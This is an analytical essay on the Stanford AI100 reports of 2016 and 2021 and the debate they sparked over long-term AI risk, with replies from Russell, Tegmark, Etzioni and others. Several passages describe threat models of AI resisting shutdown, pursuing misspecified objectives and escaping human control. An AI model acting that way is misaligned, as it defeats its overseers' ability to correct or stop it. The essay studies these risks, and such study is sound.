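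The panel knew that machines can cause harm without intending to. On page 15 it noted that a robot learning by trial and error must explore without making mistakes that hurt itself or others. On page 46 it considered AI that behaves "in ways designers do not expect", and asked who should pay when nobody could have foreseen the injury. It also pointed out that criminal law generally requires intent, so it is unclear whom to hold responsible when a machine does something that would be a crime if a person did it. The panel's summary took the absence of intent as reassurance, even though its pages on law treated unintended harm as a practical problem.

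The report could have argued that ordinary accidents are small. A car crash kills a few people, and engineers then fix the fault. To endanger humankind, a failure would have to be enormous or continue while people tried to stop it, and a machine that carries on despite opposition does seem to have long-term goals. This is a fair defence of the unstated premise, but it depends on what "self-sustaining" goals are.

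If the phrase means goals that a machine came up with itself, few people expected such machines by 2030. But on that reading, the premise that only such machines are dangerous is false, because a machine can also be dangerous while pursuing a goal that people gave it. Bostrom and Omohundro had argued that a capable enough system has a reason to stop people from switching it off, whatever its task.

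If the phrase instead means any goal that a machine pursues for a long time by making its own plans, the premise is much more plausible, but the forecast that nobody would soon build such machines needs a defence. Companies have obvious uses for a machine that can do a long task unsupervised. The panel also expected reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its actions, to move AI towards "taking actions in the real world" (page 9). The panel's argument looks convincing only if the phrase has the narrow meaning in the forecast and the broad meaning in the premise.

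Brooks wrote that a Roomba vacuum cleaner about to run into a person does not distinguish that person from any other obstacle. The Roomba is harmless because it is small and weak. A far more powerful machine that also failed to make this distinction could be very dangerous, even if it had no intent to harm people.

### The harms the panel took seriously

The panel wrote more firmly about the dangers of fearing AI than about the dangers of AI. On page 5 it predicted that if society approaches AI mainly with fear and suspicion, missteps "will result" that slow the technology or drive it underground, and safety work will suffer. It gave no example. Recent evidence pointed at least partly the other way, since Musk's worries had just led him to give $10 million for safety research. Russell and colleagues rejected the label "anti-AI", which some people had applied to their research agenda, and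 wrote that they wanted to secure AI's benefits while avoiding its pitfalls.

The panel did not dismiss every frightening film. On page 37, it used *Minority Report*, in which police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed, to explain how predictive policing might lead police to target innocent people.

The panel's boldest warning was about jobs and incomes. In the near term, it expected AI to take over tasks more often than whole jobs, and to create new kinds of work. In the long run, it thought "a majority of citizens" might find their labour worth too little to pay for an acceptable standard of living, and that without new policies the gains might go to a small group at the top (page 39). It suggested better public services or a guaranteed basic income as possible responses. Many specialised systems could together cause this, with much the same effect on workers as general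 AI. The panel wrote that it was "not too soon" to debate how to share the wealth, even though it thought the sudden replacement of all jobs highly unlikely. It could have said the same about research on loss of control, which it also had reason to consider a long-run problem.

The panel reported that some speech recognition worked poorly for women and for people with accents. Officials deciding on parole were already using software that predicts whether a prisoner will offend again. Such software can be biased even if a programmer removes race from the data, because the postal code may remain and can reveal much the same information. The panel also thought that careful design could make such software less biased than a typical human decision-maker.

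The report raised concerns about what AI could infer from personal data, and about machines that seem human. In one experiment it cited, people were more likely to tell a computer when they were born if the computer first told them when it was built. The report also said media companies could become "Big Brothers" that control which ideas each person sees (page 41), and noted that political actors were already using bots on social media and automated calls meant to suppress votes.

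The report's main example of safety in systems already in use was Tesla's semi-autonomous car, whose driver must stay alert and take over when something goes wrong. The panel saw that people would pay less attention as they came to trust the car, and so would be least reliable when they had to take over. The first death involving such a car occurred in June 2016, while the panel was still at work. This is a small loss-of-control problem, in which a person nominally supervises a machine but cannot step in quickly enough. The panel did not ask whether the problem would grow as machines became more capable.

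### Its advice to governments

The panel made three general recommendations (pages 43 and 44). First, it said governments at every level should acquire technical expertise in AI, because officials without it may block a promising application, or take a company's word and approve one that nobody has properly checked. Second, it said governments should remove obstacles to research on the fairness, security, privacy and social effects of AI. The panel mentioned two American laws, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which left it unclear whether academics and journalists could take a company's AI system apart to test it. Third, it called for more public and private funding for interdisciplinary research on AI's effects on society.

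Safety researchers would have benefited from all three. The panel listed methods to "assess and affect the safety" of AI among the research worth funding. But its sample questions were about who is responsible when a self-driving car crashes, how to prevent discrimination, who should gain from automation, and how to protect people whose skills become obsolete. None was about how to keep control of very capable systems, although the agenda attached to the open letter had a section on this.

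The panel agreed that attempts to regulate "AI" in general "would be misguided" (page 48), because AI has no clear definition and the risks differ greatly from one domain to another. It preferred to leave each use to the agency that already knew the field, such as the Food and Drug Administration for medical devices and the Federal Aviation Administration for drones.

The report also cited a study of privacy regulation by Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, who was a member of the Standing Committee. In Spain and France, strict and detailed rules had led companies to concentrate on avoiding fines. In the United States and Germany, looser goals combined with tough transparency requirements and real enforcement had led companies to hire privacy staff and take responsibility for privacy themselves. This is useful evidence on how detailed rules should be, but it is little help in deciding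 whether they should cover one industry or all of them.

The two reasons are sound for the AI the panel had in mind. A law covering everything on its spectrum would apply to thermostats, and a surgical robot does raise different problems from software that decides who gets a loan. Both reasons are much weaker for general AI, because the same system could work in hospitals, banks and police stations, and each agency would see only its own part of the risk. The panel discussed a related problem on page 45, noting that developers often assemble software from components that other companies supply for many purposes. The panel thought it was impractical to hold every supplier to the standards for the most critical uses, but unwise to allow unregulated components in systems on which people's safety depends. With general AI, one such component could be used in every industry at once.

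## How safety researchers answered and how the report was defended

Grosz, Stone and Altman (2016) emailed AAAI's members about the report slightly before its public release. They asked members not to discuss it publicly until just before midnight on 31 August, when the full text would come out, and said they would be happy to hear members' thoughts. The news stories began the next day. Over the following three months, some outlets reported the finding that AI was no *imminent* threat as a finding that AI was not dangerous.

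### How the press and Horvitz presented the finding

GeekWire, a technology news site, told readers to put away their "Terminator" nightmares "at least for the next 15 years", which fairly summarizes what the panel wrote. But the headline, which Cosmic Log's *Study* (2016) reproduces, was "AI will change our lives but won't kill us", with no time limit.

The title of Digital Trends' *Stanford study concludes next generation of robots won’t try to kill us* has a vague limit, "next generation". But it is about what robots will try to do, and the panel's finding was about whether AI is a threat. The site took the finding second-hand from the magazine Fast Company and got the wording slightly wrong. It also quoted Peter Stone, the panel's chair, who described the public's fear as a fear that robots will suddenly and "spontaneously" do things people don't want.

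By 29 November the limit had gone from the headline. Jobs & Hire's *AI Robot Isn't Dangerous To Humankind, Stanford Study Confirms* (2016), which drew on the Digital Trends story, uses the word "imminent" only in its text. Anyone who read just the headline would think Stanford had tested AI and found it safe.

HuffPost's *Being Human in the Age of Intelligent Machines*, a long and partly admiring review, gave a similar impression of the report to the job site's headline. Its writer thought there was perhaps no better source on what AI had achieved, but took the panel's most important message to be "don't be afraid!" and believed the panel had insisted that self-conscious machines acting for themselves would probably never exist. The panel had made no such claim about consciousness. The nearest thing in its report is the half-sentence about superhuman robots probably being impossible.

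The reviewer's own complaints had little to do with safety. The reviewer wrote that the Standing Committee had no social scientist and that the panel seemed to be addressing officials and judges rather than the families of people whose jobs would disappear. The reviewer also complained that the panel had ignored how thinking machines affect people's idea of themselves, although philosophers since the seventeenth century had held that thought separates people from machines. This last complaint has some merit, because the committee's charge had listed people's perception of themselves as something AI would probably affect.

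Horvitz, who had founded the study, quoted the finding accurately in slides from December 2016. One slide, headed "On Concerns with 'Rise of the Machines'", included two sentences from the report, the "no cause for concern" finding and the one about machines with long-term goals and intent. Both are about the near term. He left out the sentence about superhuman robots, which has no time limit.

Elsewhere in the same slides, Horvitz mentioned loss of control as a topic for the study and noted the AAAI panel's differing views on superintelligence, so an attentive audience could have learned that the long-term question was open. The slide about people's concerns, whose heading is the subtitle of a *Terminator* film, gave no indication of this.

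### The first replies from Tegmark and Russell

Will Knight of MIT Technology Review asked researchers outside the panel what they thought of the report. His article ran on 1 September, according to Georgia Tech's *AI Wants to Be Your Bro, Not Your Foe* (2016), and the full text is in gotcha!'s *Artificial intelligence wants to be your bro, not your foe*. Ronald Arkin, a Georgia Tech professor who studies autonomous weapons, was delighted and called the report "a refreshing change" from "the so-called experts of doom".

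Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, agreed with the panel about AI's opportunities but thought the panel might have dismissed the risks from unforeseen technological shifts too hastily. He called the claim that superhuman robots are probably impossible "controversial", and said some AI researchers viewed it as "too pessimistic".

"Pessimistic" here means pessimistic about what AI can achieve. The panel's members saw themselves as avoiding both hype and gloom, but they were calm on this point because they expected so little of the technology. Anyone who expected more of it had more reason to worry. Tegmark's remark about unforeseen shifts was also hard for the panel to answer, since the panel had written in its report that few people in 2000 had predicted the self-driving cars of 2015.

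Stuart Russell replied to Knight by email. He accepted the sentence that most of the headlines were based on, and agreed that there was no cause for concern about an *imminent* threat. But he rejected "the conclusion, implied by the report's dismissal" of people with long-term concerns, "that there is no long-term risk".

Russell's reading of what the panel implied seems fair, and the HuffPost reviewer, who had no stake in the safety debate, read the report in much the same way. The panel's defenders could reply that it was writing about the years to 2030 and had claimed nothing about later ones. That is true of the finding on page 4 but not of the sentence on page 6, because calling something probably impossible is a claim about later years too. The panel also contrasted its views with "fantastic predictions" and frightening films, and never mentioned that some computer scientists had made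 a sober case for long-term risk.

In Knight's article, panel member Oren Etzioni called the report "a coming-of-age moment for the field". He said the extreme hype was wrong and "the fearmongering is not based on any data". He expected "the extremists" to ignore the report and hoped thoughtful people would not.

Asking for data was reasonable, but the panel had offered none for its claim about superhuman robots either. Nobody in 2016 could have had direct data on machines much more capable than people, so both sides had to rely on arguments about how such machines would behave.

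Astro Teller, another panelist, defended the report in his own post. Quartz's *Not even brightest minds in artificial intelligence can tell you* quoted him as saying that every new technology can be misused, and that even clearly beneficial ones have side effects people should deal with thoughtfully. The article called it "unsurprising" for AI researchers to conclude that others should leave their work unhindered, but added that they might be right.

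The organisations most concerned with long-term risk gave the report little attention. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's September newsletter (MIRI, 2016) gave it one line, which linked to Teller's post and described him as optimistic. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI September, 2016 Newsletter* (2016) did not mention the report, although Tegmark had criticised it in the press that month.

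That newsletter does, however, feature David Parkes, one of the seventeen members of the panel that wrote the 2016 report. The institute was paying for his research through the safety programme that Musk had funded. Parkes described the work as aligning incentives so that autonomous AI systems act in ways that are good "for society more broadly". He was thus doing safety research with money from the people the report seemed to dismiss, so the two camps were less separate than Arkin's phrase about experts of doom suggests.

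### Etzioni's survey and the reply to it

In February 2016 Bostrom spoke at the AAAI conference where the panel drafted its report. In a discussion afterwards, Etzioni made the audience laugh by pointing out that the talk contained no data. The next month AAAI sent a survey on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its fellows, people it has recognized for a long record of significant work in AI.

According to AI Impacts, the anonymous survey had one question. It gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", and asked when "we will achieve" it. The fellows apparently chose one of four answers. Of the 80 who replied, six chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years, and 20 chose never.

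Etzioni published these results in MIT Technology Review on 20 September, less than three weeks after the panel's report. He counted anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", and by that definition 92.5% of the fellows did not expect superintelligence in the foreseeable future. According to the article's subtitle, few of the people who should really know "believe AI is a threat to humanity".

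Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell replied to Etzioni in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that he had asked respondents only about a date, not about a threat to humanity. Russell knew how misleading the inference was because he had taken the survey himself. He had answered "more than 25 years", so Etzioni had in effect counted him among the people who saw no threat.

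Bostrom's case did not depend on an early date either. He had written in *Superintelligence* that it was "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough was near, and he thought the experts he surveyed had put too little probability on late dates. Dafoe and Russell found Etzioni's results entirely consistent with the earlier survey he was trying to refute. More than half of the respondents to that survey had thought it would take over 25 years to reach a 50% chance of even human-level intelligence. Dafoe and Russell added that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore climate change.

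Müller and Bostrom had asked about harm, which Etzioni had not. More than half of the most-cited AI researchers who replied to them gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machines would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. Dafoe and Russell emphasized this figure, but it is weak evidence. Only 29 people in that group replied, so "more than half" could be as few as 15, and the figure combines mildly bad outcomes with catastrophe.

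They also suggested that Etzioni could have used the headline "75 percent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable". This was meant as a jab, but it has the same fault as his article. Someone who chose "more than 25 years" might have had 2045 or the year 3000 in mind, and might have been nearly certain or only guessing. The survey does support the panel's view that superintelligence was not close, but it contains no information about how dangerous superintelligence would be.

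Etzioni responded on 2 November and apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed with Dafoe and Russell that scientists should use data to assess claims about risk, and he thought his article had supplied such data. He also agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He wrote that they still differed on many details, "but time will tell". He did not defend the inference from "more than 25 years" to "no threat".

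Dafoe and Russell were arguing with Etzioni about Bostrom's book, and neither they nor Etzioni, in his response, mentioned the AI100 report. The exchange still matters for judging the report because Etzioni, a member of its panel, was defending, under his own name and with numbers, the inference the panel had made in its summary, from "not soon" to "no cause for concern".

### Russell's fuller answer in *Human Compatible*

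Russell returned to the subject in his 2019 book for general readers, *Human Compatible*, and this time he named the report. He made the argument in a chapter called "The Not-So-Great Debate" and adapted it for a magazine as *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. He quoted the sentence about superhuman robots and wrote that, as far as he knew, this was the first time serious AI researchers had publicly held that human-level or superhuman AI is impossible, and that they had done so while the field was progressing extremely fast.

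He compared the panel to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure for cancer. He wrote that the panel gave "no arguments or evidence whatever", and he could not see what evidence could show that no possible arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. He suspected that the real motive was tribalism, an instinct to defend the field against perceived attacks. If so, he found it strange to defend AI by promising that it would fail.

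Russell slightly overstated the panel's claim, which was about superhuman robots rather than human-level AI and was qualified with "probably". His cancer comparison also depends on his view that the goal of AI is to build machines with human-level or superhuman intelligence. Many of the panelists spent their careers on narrower systems that help people do particular things, and such work can succeed completely without producing a superhuman machine. They are closer to a biologist who doubts that there will be one cure for all cancers but still believes in treating each of them.

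Russell's main criticism, that the panel gave no reason for its claim, still holds despite these points. His only evidence for the charge of tribalism was the oddness of the claim itself. The panel could instead have made the claim in haste, since it drafted much of its text in a single day, or to reassure people who had just seen a lot of frightening headlines.

His next argument applies even if superintelligence is far off. When to start worrying about a serious problem depends on both when it will arrive and how long it will take to prepare a solution. If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, people would start preparing at once rather than wait until 2068, because they could not know in advance how much time they would need.

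The latest safe time to start work on making superintelligence safe is its arrival date minus the years the work takes. If the work takes 25 years, the six fellows in Etzioni's survey who expected superintelligence in 10 to 25 years should have wanted the work to begin by 2016. Someone who expected superintelligence in 2090 could wait until 2065 if they were sure of both the arrival date and the time required, but hardly anyone was sure of either.

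The asteroid comparison favors Russell's argument because astronomers can calculate an orbit, so they would know that the collision was coming and roughly what they had to deflect. In 2016 researchers did not know what a superintelligent system would look like, and work done too early on the wrong kind of machine might have been useless. Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher, had made a similar complaint, comparing worry about superintelligence to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replied that Ng's comparison leaves out the money already going into more capable AI. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move everybody to Mars without considering what they would breathe there.

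A stronger answer to the complaint is that Russell had a concrete research programme. He argued that AI's "standard model", in which people give a machine a fixed objective to pursue, was already flawed and needed fixing. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) explains his alternative with a machine told to make paperclips. The machine treats the order as evidence about what the person wants, not as its goal. If it thinks there is even a small chance that the order means something drastic, it asks first. If it starts turning the person's dog into paperclips and the person lunges for the off switch, it learns from the lunge that it was going wrong and lets itself be switched off.

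This programme had large gaps. A machine that learns what someone wants has to start with some range of possibilities. Suppose a person values paperclips at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. The machine would never discover this pattern if its range left it out, but it would learn nothing general if the range included every conceivable pattern. Russell acknowledged that nobody had a working system that solved this problem. But researchers could only find such gaps by doing the work, and they were able to start long before anyone had built a superintelligent machine.

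Russell also challenged the idea behind the panel's reassurance, that a machine must have hostile intent to be dangerous. Rodney Brooks, a panelist, had argued elsewhere that no program could be clever enough to subvert human society to achieve a goal people had given it, yet fail to understand the problems it was causing them. Russell replied that the machine might understand those problems perfectly well, but would have no reason to treat them as problems if they concerned things that people value but left out of its goal. He gave the example of a self-driving car, which does not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 just because it becomes a better driver.

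Dafoe and Russell had made the point more briefly in 2016, writing that the risk "need not arise from spontaneous malevolent consciousness". Stone had told the press that people feared robots acting spontaneously, and Quartz had summarised the panel's view as a warning about the unintended consequences of helpful AI rather than about evil AI. The danger Russell described is one such consequence, so the panel could have included it without changing its view of films.

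The panel had predicted that fear and suspicion would slow AI and harm safety work. Etzioni had complained in his September article that doom-laden predictions leave out the medical errors and car accidents that AI could prevent. Russell replied that nobody would be building AI without such benefits, and that the benefits would not come if the risks were left uncontrolled. His example was nuclear power. From 1991 to 2010, the industry added net capacity at about a tenth of its yearly rate just before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Public fear was surely part of the reason, as the panel would have expected, but the fear followed an accident. A field that wants to avoid a backlash therefore has good reason to listen to people who point out possible accidents.

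Slate Star Codex, a blog widely read among people interested in AI risk, quoted Russell's whole passage on the report and agreed with him. Its author thought the case was strong because Russell claimed so little. Bostrom had explored sudden takeovers and other extreme scenarios, but Russell argued only that AI will eventually become smarter than people if technology keeps advancing, and that "maybe we should worry about this".

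### What Grosz and Stone wrote in 2018

Grosz and Stone, who chaired the committee and the panel, came closest to an official defence of the report in their 2018 column, a year before Russell's book. Part of the column described reactions to the report and its uses, including coverage in The New York Times and The Christian Science Monitor and on NPR, the BBC and CBC radio, requests to translate it, and its use in AI classes. Finland's prime minister had also invited Stone to speak when announcing a national AI strategy in February 2017.

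They also wrote that the report had helped shape a series of workshops sponsored by the White House science office, and the reports that followed. GeekWire had reported on 1 September 2016 that the White House was already reviewing the results of that year's workshops. If these were the same workshops, the panel must have influenced them through its members or drafts, since nobody outside the panel had yet seen the finished text.

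They responded to criticism briefly, acknowledging readers' complaint about the panel's narrow membership but not mentioning Tegmark, Russell or the sentence about superhuman robots. They said the panel had given little weight to the extreme views common "in the popular press" because it wanted to offer a "balanced and sober assessment by the people at the heart" of the technology.

This is a poor answer to Russell, who wrote the field's leading textbook and was about as central to the field as anyone on the panel, unlike a voice from the popular press. Calling a view excessive also assumes that one already knows roughly what is true, and a position halfway between two others can be just as wrong as either.

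Grosz and Stone's better argument was that people misjudge machines. Observers who see a program drive a car tend to credit it with a general intelligence it does not have. Grosz and Stone thought this habit "leads people astray", and they were largely right about the AI of 2018. Their argument is a good reason not to infer from a victory at Go that superintelligence is near, but Russell had not made that inference, and he had agreed with the panel about the near term from the first day.

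### Disagreements of fact and of emphasis

Grosz and Stone cited the philosopher James Moor's remark that people who argue about ethics mostly agree on values and disagree on the facts. In this dispute the two sides also agreed on one of the most important facts, as none of the report's critics in these exchanges thought that superintelligence was about to arrive. The economist Robin Hanson noted in *Russell's Human Compatible*, on Overcoming Bias, that Russell's guess in *Human Compatible* was about eighty years, which Russell called more conservative than the typical AI researcher's. Russell may have been more sceptical about timing than some members of the panel.

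The safety researchers and the panel did disagree on a factual question, whether superhuman machines are possible. Almost no one defended the panel's claim. Horvitz left it off his slide, Grosz and Stone did not repeat it, and three-quarters of the fellows in Etzioni's own survey expected superintelligence eventually.

Another factual disagreement was about how suddenly AI can progress, and both sides relied mostly on judgement. The panel did not expect sudden jumps in AI's techniques. Tegmark worried about such jumps, and Russell wrote that if only one conceptual breakthrough were missing, superintelligence "could arrive quite suddenly". His estimate of eighty years was therefore a guess with a wide margin of error, and he did not offer it as a reason to relax.

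On most other matters the two sides differed in emphasis. Both wanted research on AI safety, and Parkes was doing some. Tegmark shared Etzioni's wish to talk about benefits. In a later joint interview with the radio station KUOW, Etzioni said people were too afraid, and Tegmark said "we really have to have more focus on the upside". *Human Compatible* quotes a joke about how close the two sides were, in which the "skeptics" think a couple of bright people should start work on the problem but nobody should panic, and the "believers" think nobody should panic but a couple of bright people should start work on it.

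The joke leaves out a real disagreement, which involved funding, over how much work to do and how soon. In the week the report came out, Russell announced a new research centre for safe AI, with a $5.6 million grant from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Katja Grace and John Salvatier ran a larger survey that year with Dafoe and others, described in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), and unlike Etzioni they asked machine-learning researchers about risk. Their results give some idea of how many of Russell's colleagues would have approved. Most accepted that AI with badly chosen goals could be a real problem, according to Slate Star Codex. But 63% thought working on it now was less valuable than working on the field's other problems, 28% thought it equally valuable, and only about 8% thought it more valuable.

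These researchers mostly agreed with Russell that there was a long-term risk and with the panel that it was not a priority. A similar survey in 2023 suggests that they did not come to see the risk as negligible. The 2,778 researchers surveyed gave an average estimate of 5% for the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) asked whether that was good or bad.

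Whether the majority in 2016 was right to put the problem off depends on how long it takes to make very capable AI safe. Etzioni had asked his colleagues only when such AI would arrive, and the panel did not estimate how long the safety work would take. Neither did Russell, but he saw that uncertainty as a reason to start early.

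## The 2021 report and its account of AI's dangers

AI100 published *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* in September 2021, five years after the first report. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, chaired the panel that wrote it. When Littman, Ajunwa and colleagues (2022) added the report to a public archive of research papers in October 2022, they wrote in the abstract that AI had made a major leap from the laboratory into people's lives, which made it more urgent to understand the harm it could do. They meant mainly the harm existing systems were already doing. The panel wrote very little about machines more capable than people, although some articles about the report suggested otherwise.

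### Twelve questions in place of a city and a date

The Standing Committee changed the study's design partly because of feedback on the first report. AI100 does not say in the preface whose feedback this was. The HuffPost reviewer who objected to the lack of social scientists in 2016 gave feedback of this kind. The panel had suggested that poor people would benefit from online college classes, and the reviewer pointed out that someone living on a dollar a day is unlikely to own an iPad.

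The committee added members who knew more about ethics and the social sciences, and in 2019 it funded two workshops, chosen from more than 100 proposals. One was about using AI to predict what people will do, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. The other was about using AI to help people care for one another. The committee dropped the 2016 report's focus on a North American city because loans, prison sentences and healthcare affect people everywhere, and it wanted to study AI's effects on societies worldwide.

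The 2021 report dropped the focus on 2030 because the committee wanted reports that readers could compare. Horvitz had remarked that it takes at least two points to define a line, and the reports could not show a trend if each panel answered different questions. The committee therefore wrote twelve standing questions, which it hoped later panels would answer too, and added one question from each workshop. The standing questions cover topics including the most important advances in AI, public opinion, the role of governments, the prospects for more general AI, and the most pressing dangers.

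The committee also asked the panel to reflect on the first report. Julie Shah, the only person to sit on both panels, led this work, which became AI100's *Annotations on the 2016 Report* (2021).

The standing questions made general AI hard for later panels to skip. But none of the twelve questions names a year, so a panel can answer them all without making a forecast that anyone could later check. The 2021 panel mostly avoided such forecasts and wrote about what it expected "in the near future". The first panel's dates had allowed the second panel to check its predictions. Next to a passage on transport that named 2020, the second panel wrote that the prediction was "overly optimistic, in retrospect".

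The question about dangers is also limited to the most *pressing* ones, which favours harm that is already happening over later harm that might be far worse. No standing question is about the gravest dangers or loss of control.

### The new panel

The second panel also had 17 members, but only eight were computer scientists or roboticists. The other nine included a philosopher (Shannon Vallor), a psychologist (Steven Sloman), a political scientist who studies military innovation (Michael Horowitz), two economists and two sociologists with law degrees. The 2016 panel had three members from outside computing. In Stanford HAI's *New Report Assesses Progress and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Littman said he was "very pleasantly surprised" by how much the social scientists knew about AI.

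The panel's geographic makeup changed less. Four members worked outside North America, in Britain, Japan and Australia, up from two in 2016. No member was based in Africa, Latin America or China, which is a weakness in a report about societies worldwide.

The panel still had no specialist in long-term risk. The closest was Gillian Hadfield, an economist and law professor at the University of Toronto. She works with technologists on building AI that is aligned with human values, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New report from AI100 Study Panel examines biggest promises*. None of the 17 biographies in the report mentions existential risk. Horvitz, who had put loss of control on AI100's original list of topics, left the Standing Committee in 2019.

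The panel members thanked Peter Stone, who now chaired the Standing Committee, for finding ways around their "not-uncommon differences of opinion". Like the first panel, they did not say what they disagreed about.

### The dangers the panel called most pressing

AI100's *SQ10. What are the most pressing dangers of AI?* (2021) discusses four dangers at length. One is "techno-solutionism", the belief that AI is a cure for society's problems when it is only a tool. People who believe this may hand a decision to an algorithm because they expect it to be less biased than a person. Amazon, for example, had to discard a recruiting tool in 2018 because it had learned from past hiring data and was biased against women. Toby Walsh, a member of the AI100 panel, gave a newer example in Axios' *When AI breaks bad* (2021). Australia was about to let police in two large states use facial recognition to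 check that people in COVID-19 quarantine were at home, and Walsh complained that this had happened "without any debate".

The panel also warned against treating a statistical estimate as a fact, especially in courts and policing. Suppose software gives each of 100 defendants a 60% chance of committing another crime, and it is exactly right. Forty of them will not offend again, but a judge who treats the score as certain will treat all 100 as future criminals. The panel's own example was PredPol, software that forecasts where crime will happen. Kristian Lum and William Isaac found in 2016 that its approach disproportionately flagged areas with more non-white and low-income residents. The panel could cite this case study, whereas the first panel had used a film to illustrate the dangers of predictive policing.

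Disinformation was the third danger. The panel described deepfakes (realistic fake images and videos) and online bots that post in large numbers to make an opinion look more popular than it is. Criminals, hostile states or interest groups can use both. The panel feared that people would lose any shared sense of what is true, and wrote that AI could become "a threat to democracy and a tool for fascism".

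In medicine, the panel worried about systems that work badly for some patients. Its clearest example was an algorithm from Optum that helped decide who should get extra care. The designers made sure it did not use race, but they had it predict each patient's cost to the health system as a measure of how ill the patient was. Care for Black patients costs on average $1,800 less a year than care for white patients with the same needs, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score.

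The 2021 report supports its account of harm much better than the first panel did, because it gives a real case for nearly every danger. But three of the four dangers are largely about discrimination, and the report doesn't estimate how many people any of them affects or rank them by severity. The Optum case also shows a problem broader than discrimination. The system's designers wanted to find the sickest patients but chose a goal that was easier to measure, so the system optimized for the wrong thing without any ill intent. Safety researchers fear the same kind of mistake in far more capable machines.

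### Loss of control

The panel did mention that fear in the opening paragraph of its answer on dangers. Citing Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem*, it wrote that as AI systems become more capable and more deeply built into society, "the implications of losing meaningful control over them become more concerning". It then described new research to make AI depend less on explicit objectives, which people can easily get wrong, and cited a progress report from the research centre that Stuart Russell had launched in 2016. After these two sentences it turned to machines that can spy and kill at scale, and then to the four dangers above.

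The first panel cited no research on long-term risk and took comfort in machines having no goals or intent of their own. In two sentences, the second panel conceded a good deal by accepting that a badly chosen objective is a problem in itself. The panel did not explain how people might lose control, how likely this was, or what governments should do about it.

The 2021 report discussed aligned AI at greater length among the field's great challenges. The panel wrote that perhaps the most inspiring challenge is to build machines that work smoothly with people and make decisions in line with "fluid and complex human values and preferences". It thought it naive to expect engineers to find a core set of universal values and build them into machines. Even "do not kill" has exceptions that differ between societies, and engineers who design a motorway accept that some people will die on it. A machine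 would therefore have to recognize local norms and adapt as they change, and outsiders would need to be able to review its reasons.

This is a serious account of *whose* values a machine should follow, but Russell asked how to ensure that a very capable machine keeps accepting correction. A machine could understand local norms very well and still not accept correction. The panel came closest to his question in an annotation to the first report's preface, where it named Russell and described the alignment problem as building powerful AI whose objectives fit human values. It suggested that the key to keeping such systems under human control may be to think of AI as augmenting human intelligence rather than replacing it. That is sensible advice about what to build, but a company that sets out to build an assistant can still give it the wrong objective.

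### Progress towards general AI

Littman's panel defined general AI as AI with the flexibility and adaptability of human intelligence, and classed every leading AI application of 2021 as specialised. AI100's *SQ5. What are the prospects for more general artificial intelligence?* nevertheless reported important progress on three abilities.

AI systems can learn without labelled examples. Researchers give a system an incomplete sentence, such as "I really enjoyed reading your...", and train it to predict that the next word is more likely to be "book" than "coffee". Because the text itself contains the answer, the system can learn from enormous amounts of writing. This method worked especially well with the transformer, a type of neural network that gives more weight to the parts of a passage that matter most for the prediction, even if they are far apart. Researchers had used transformers on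 text, images and protein structures. With little or no extra training, the same system could match the best results on a difficult new task.

Another challenge is learning new tasks without forgetting old ones. A neural network trained on a new task often loses its skill at earlier ones. Researchers had made progress by training a network on many tasks so that what it learned was useful for all of them, and by switching parts of the network on and off.

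The panel also saw progress in transferring skills to new situations. The Go program AlphaGo was rewarded only for winning, and that reward is of no use outside the game. Researchers were now trying rewards that make sense in any setting, such as for exploring something unfamiliar or for making a wrong prediction, since a system can learn from its mistakes. The panel cautioned that although the method behind AlphaGo's successors was general, each program it produced had learned strategies for only one game.

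The panel said AI lacked common sense, by which it meant the vast and mostly unconscious knowledge that people have about the world, an understanding of cause and effect, and the ability to see analogies. AI was "very far from human abilities in all these areas".

The panel gave no date or probability for general AI, and it sounded surer in the summary of its answer than elsewhere that AI needs a closer connection to the physical world. In the summary, it wrote that AI without such a connection "will likely remain very far from human abilities". In the full answer, it wrote that such AI will "perhaps" never gain common sense or general intelligence. In its discussion of cause and effect, it called it an open question whether a system could learn good causal models of complex things from text alone.

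The 2021 report also doubted deep learning, the method behind most of the progress. The panel knew of research showing that language models improve predictably as they and their training data grow, but thought deep learning was running into limits of computing power, data and reliability, and that its dominance "may be coming to an end". Fourteen months later, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a deep learning system that seriously tested that judgement.

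The first panel's best argument was that each application takes years of specialised work. The progress the second panel described had already weakened that argument, because by 2021 researchers could adapt one language model to many tasks with a little extra training. But in its annotation to that page, the second panel wrote only that general AI still did not exist and that there had been some progress towards it.

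### What it said about superintelligence

The word "superintelligence" does not appear in the panel's answers on dangers and on general AI, in its summaries of all 14 answers, or in its conclusions. In the closest passage, which is about public opinion, the panel wrote that people's understanding of AI was "starting to move beyond Terminator and robot overlord fears" and towards concerns about discrimination, inequality and jobs.

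The 2021 report also objected to stories about a battle for dominance between AI and people, because it said they feed the false idea that technology shapes society in ways people cannot control. It said that a minority still spread this idea, and cited an article about Elon Musk's plan to prevent an AI apocalypse by merging people with machines. This is a fair criticism of fatalism, but it does not apply to Russell or the signatories of the 2015 open letter, who asked for research because they thought people could still affect the outcome.

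In October 2021 the World Economic Forum carried *Major new report explains the risks and rewards of artificial intelligence*, an article by Walsh and Liz Sonenberg, a member of the Standing Committee. According to them, the panel had argued that worries about superintelligent machines and widespread job losses were "still premature". They wrote that it was mainly concerned about "incompetent machines of inferior intelligence", not malevolent machines of superior intelligence.

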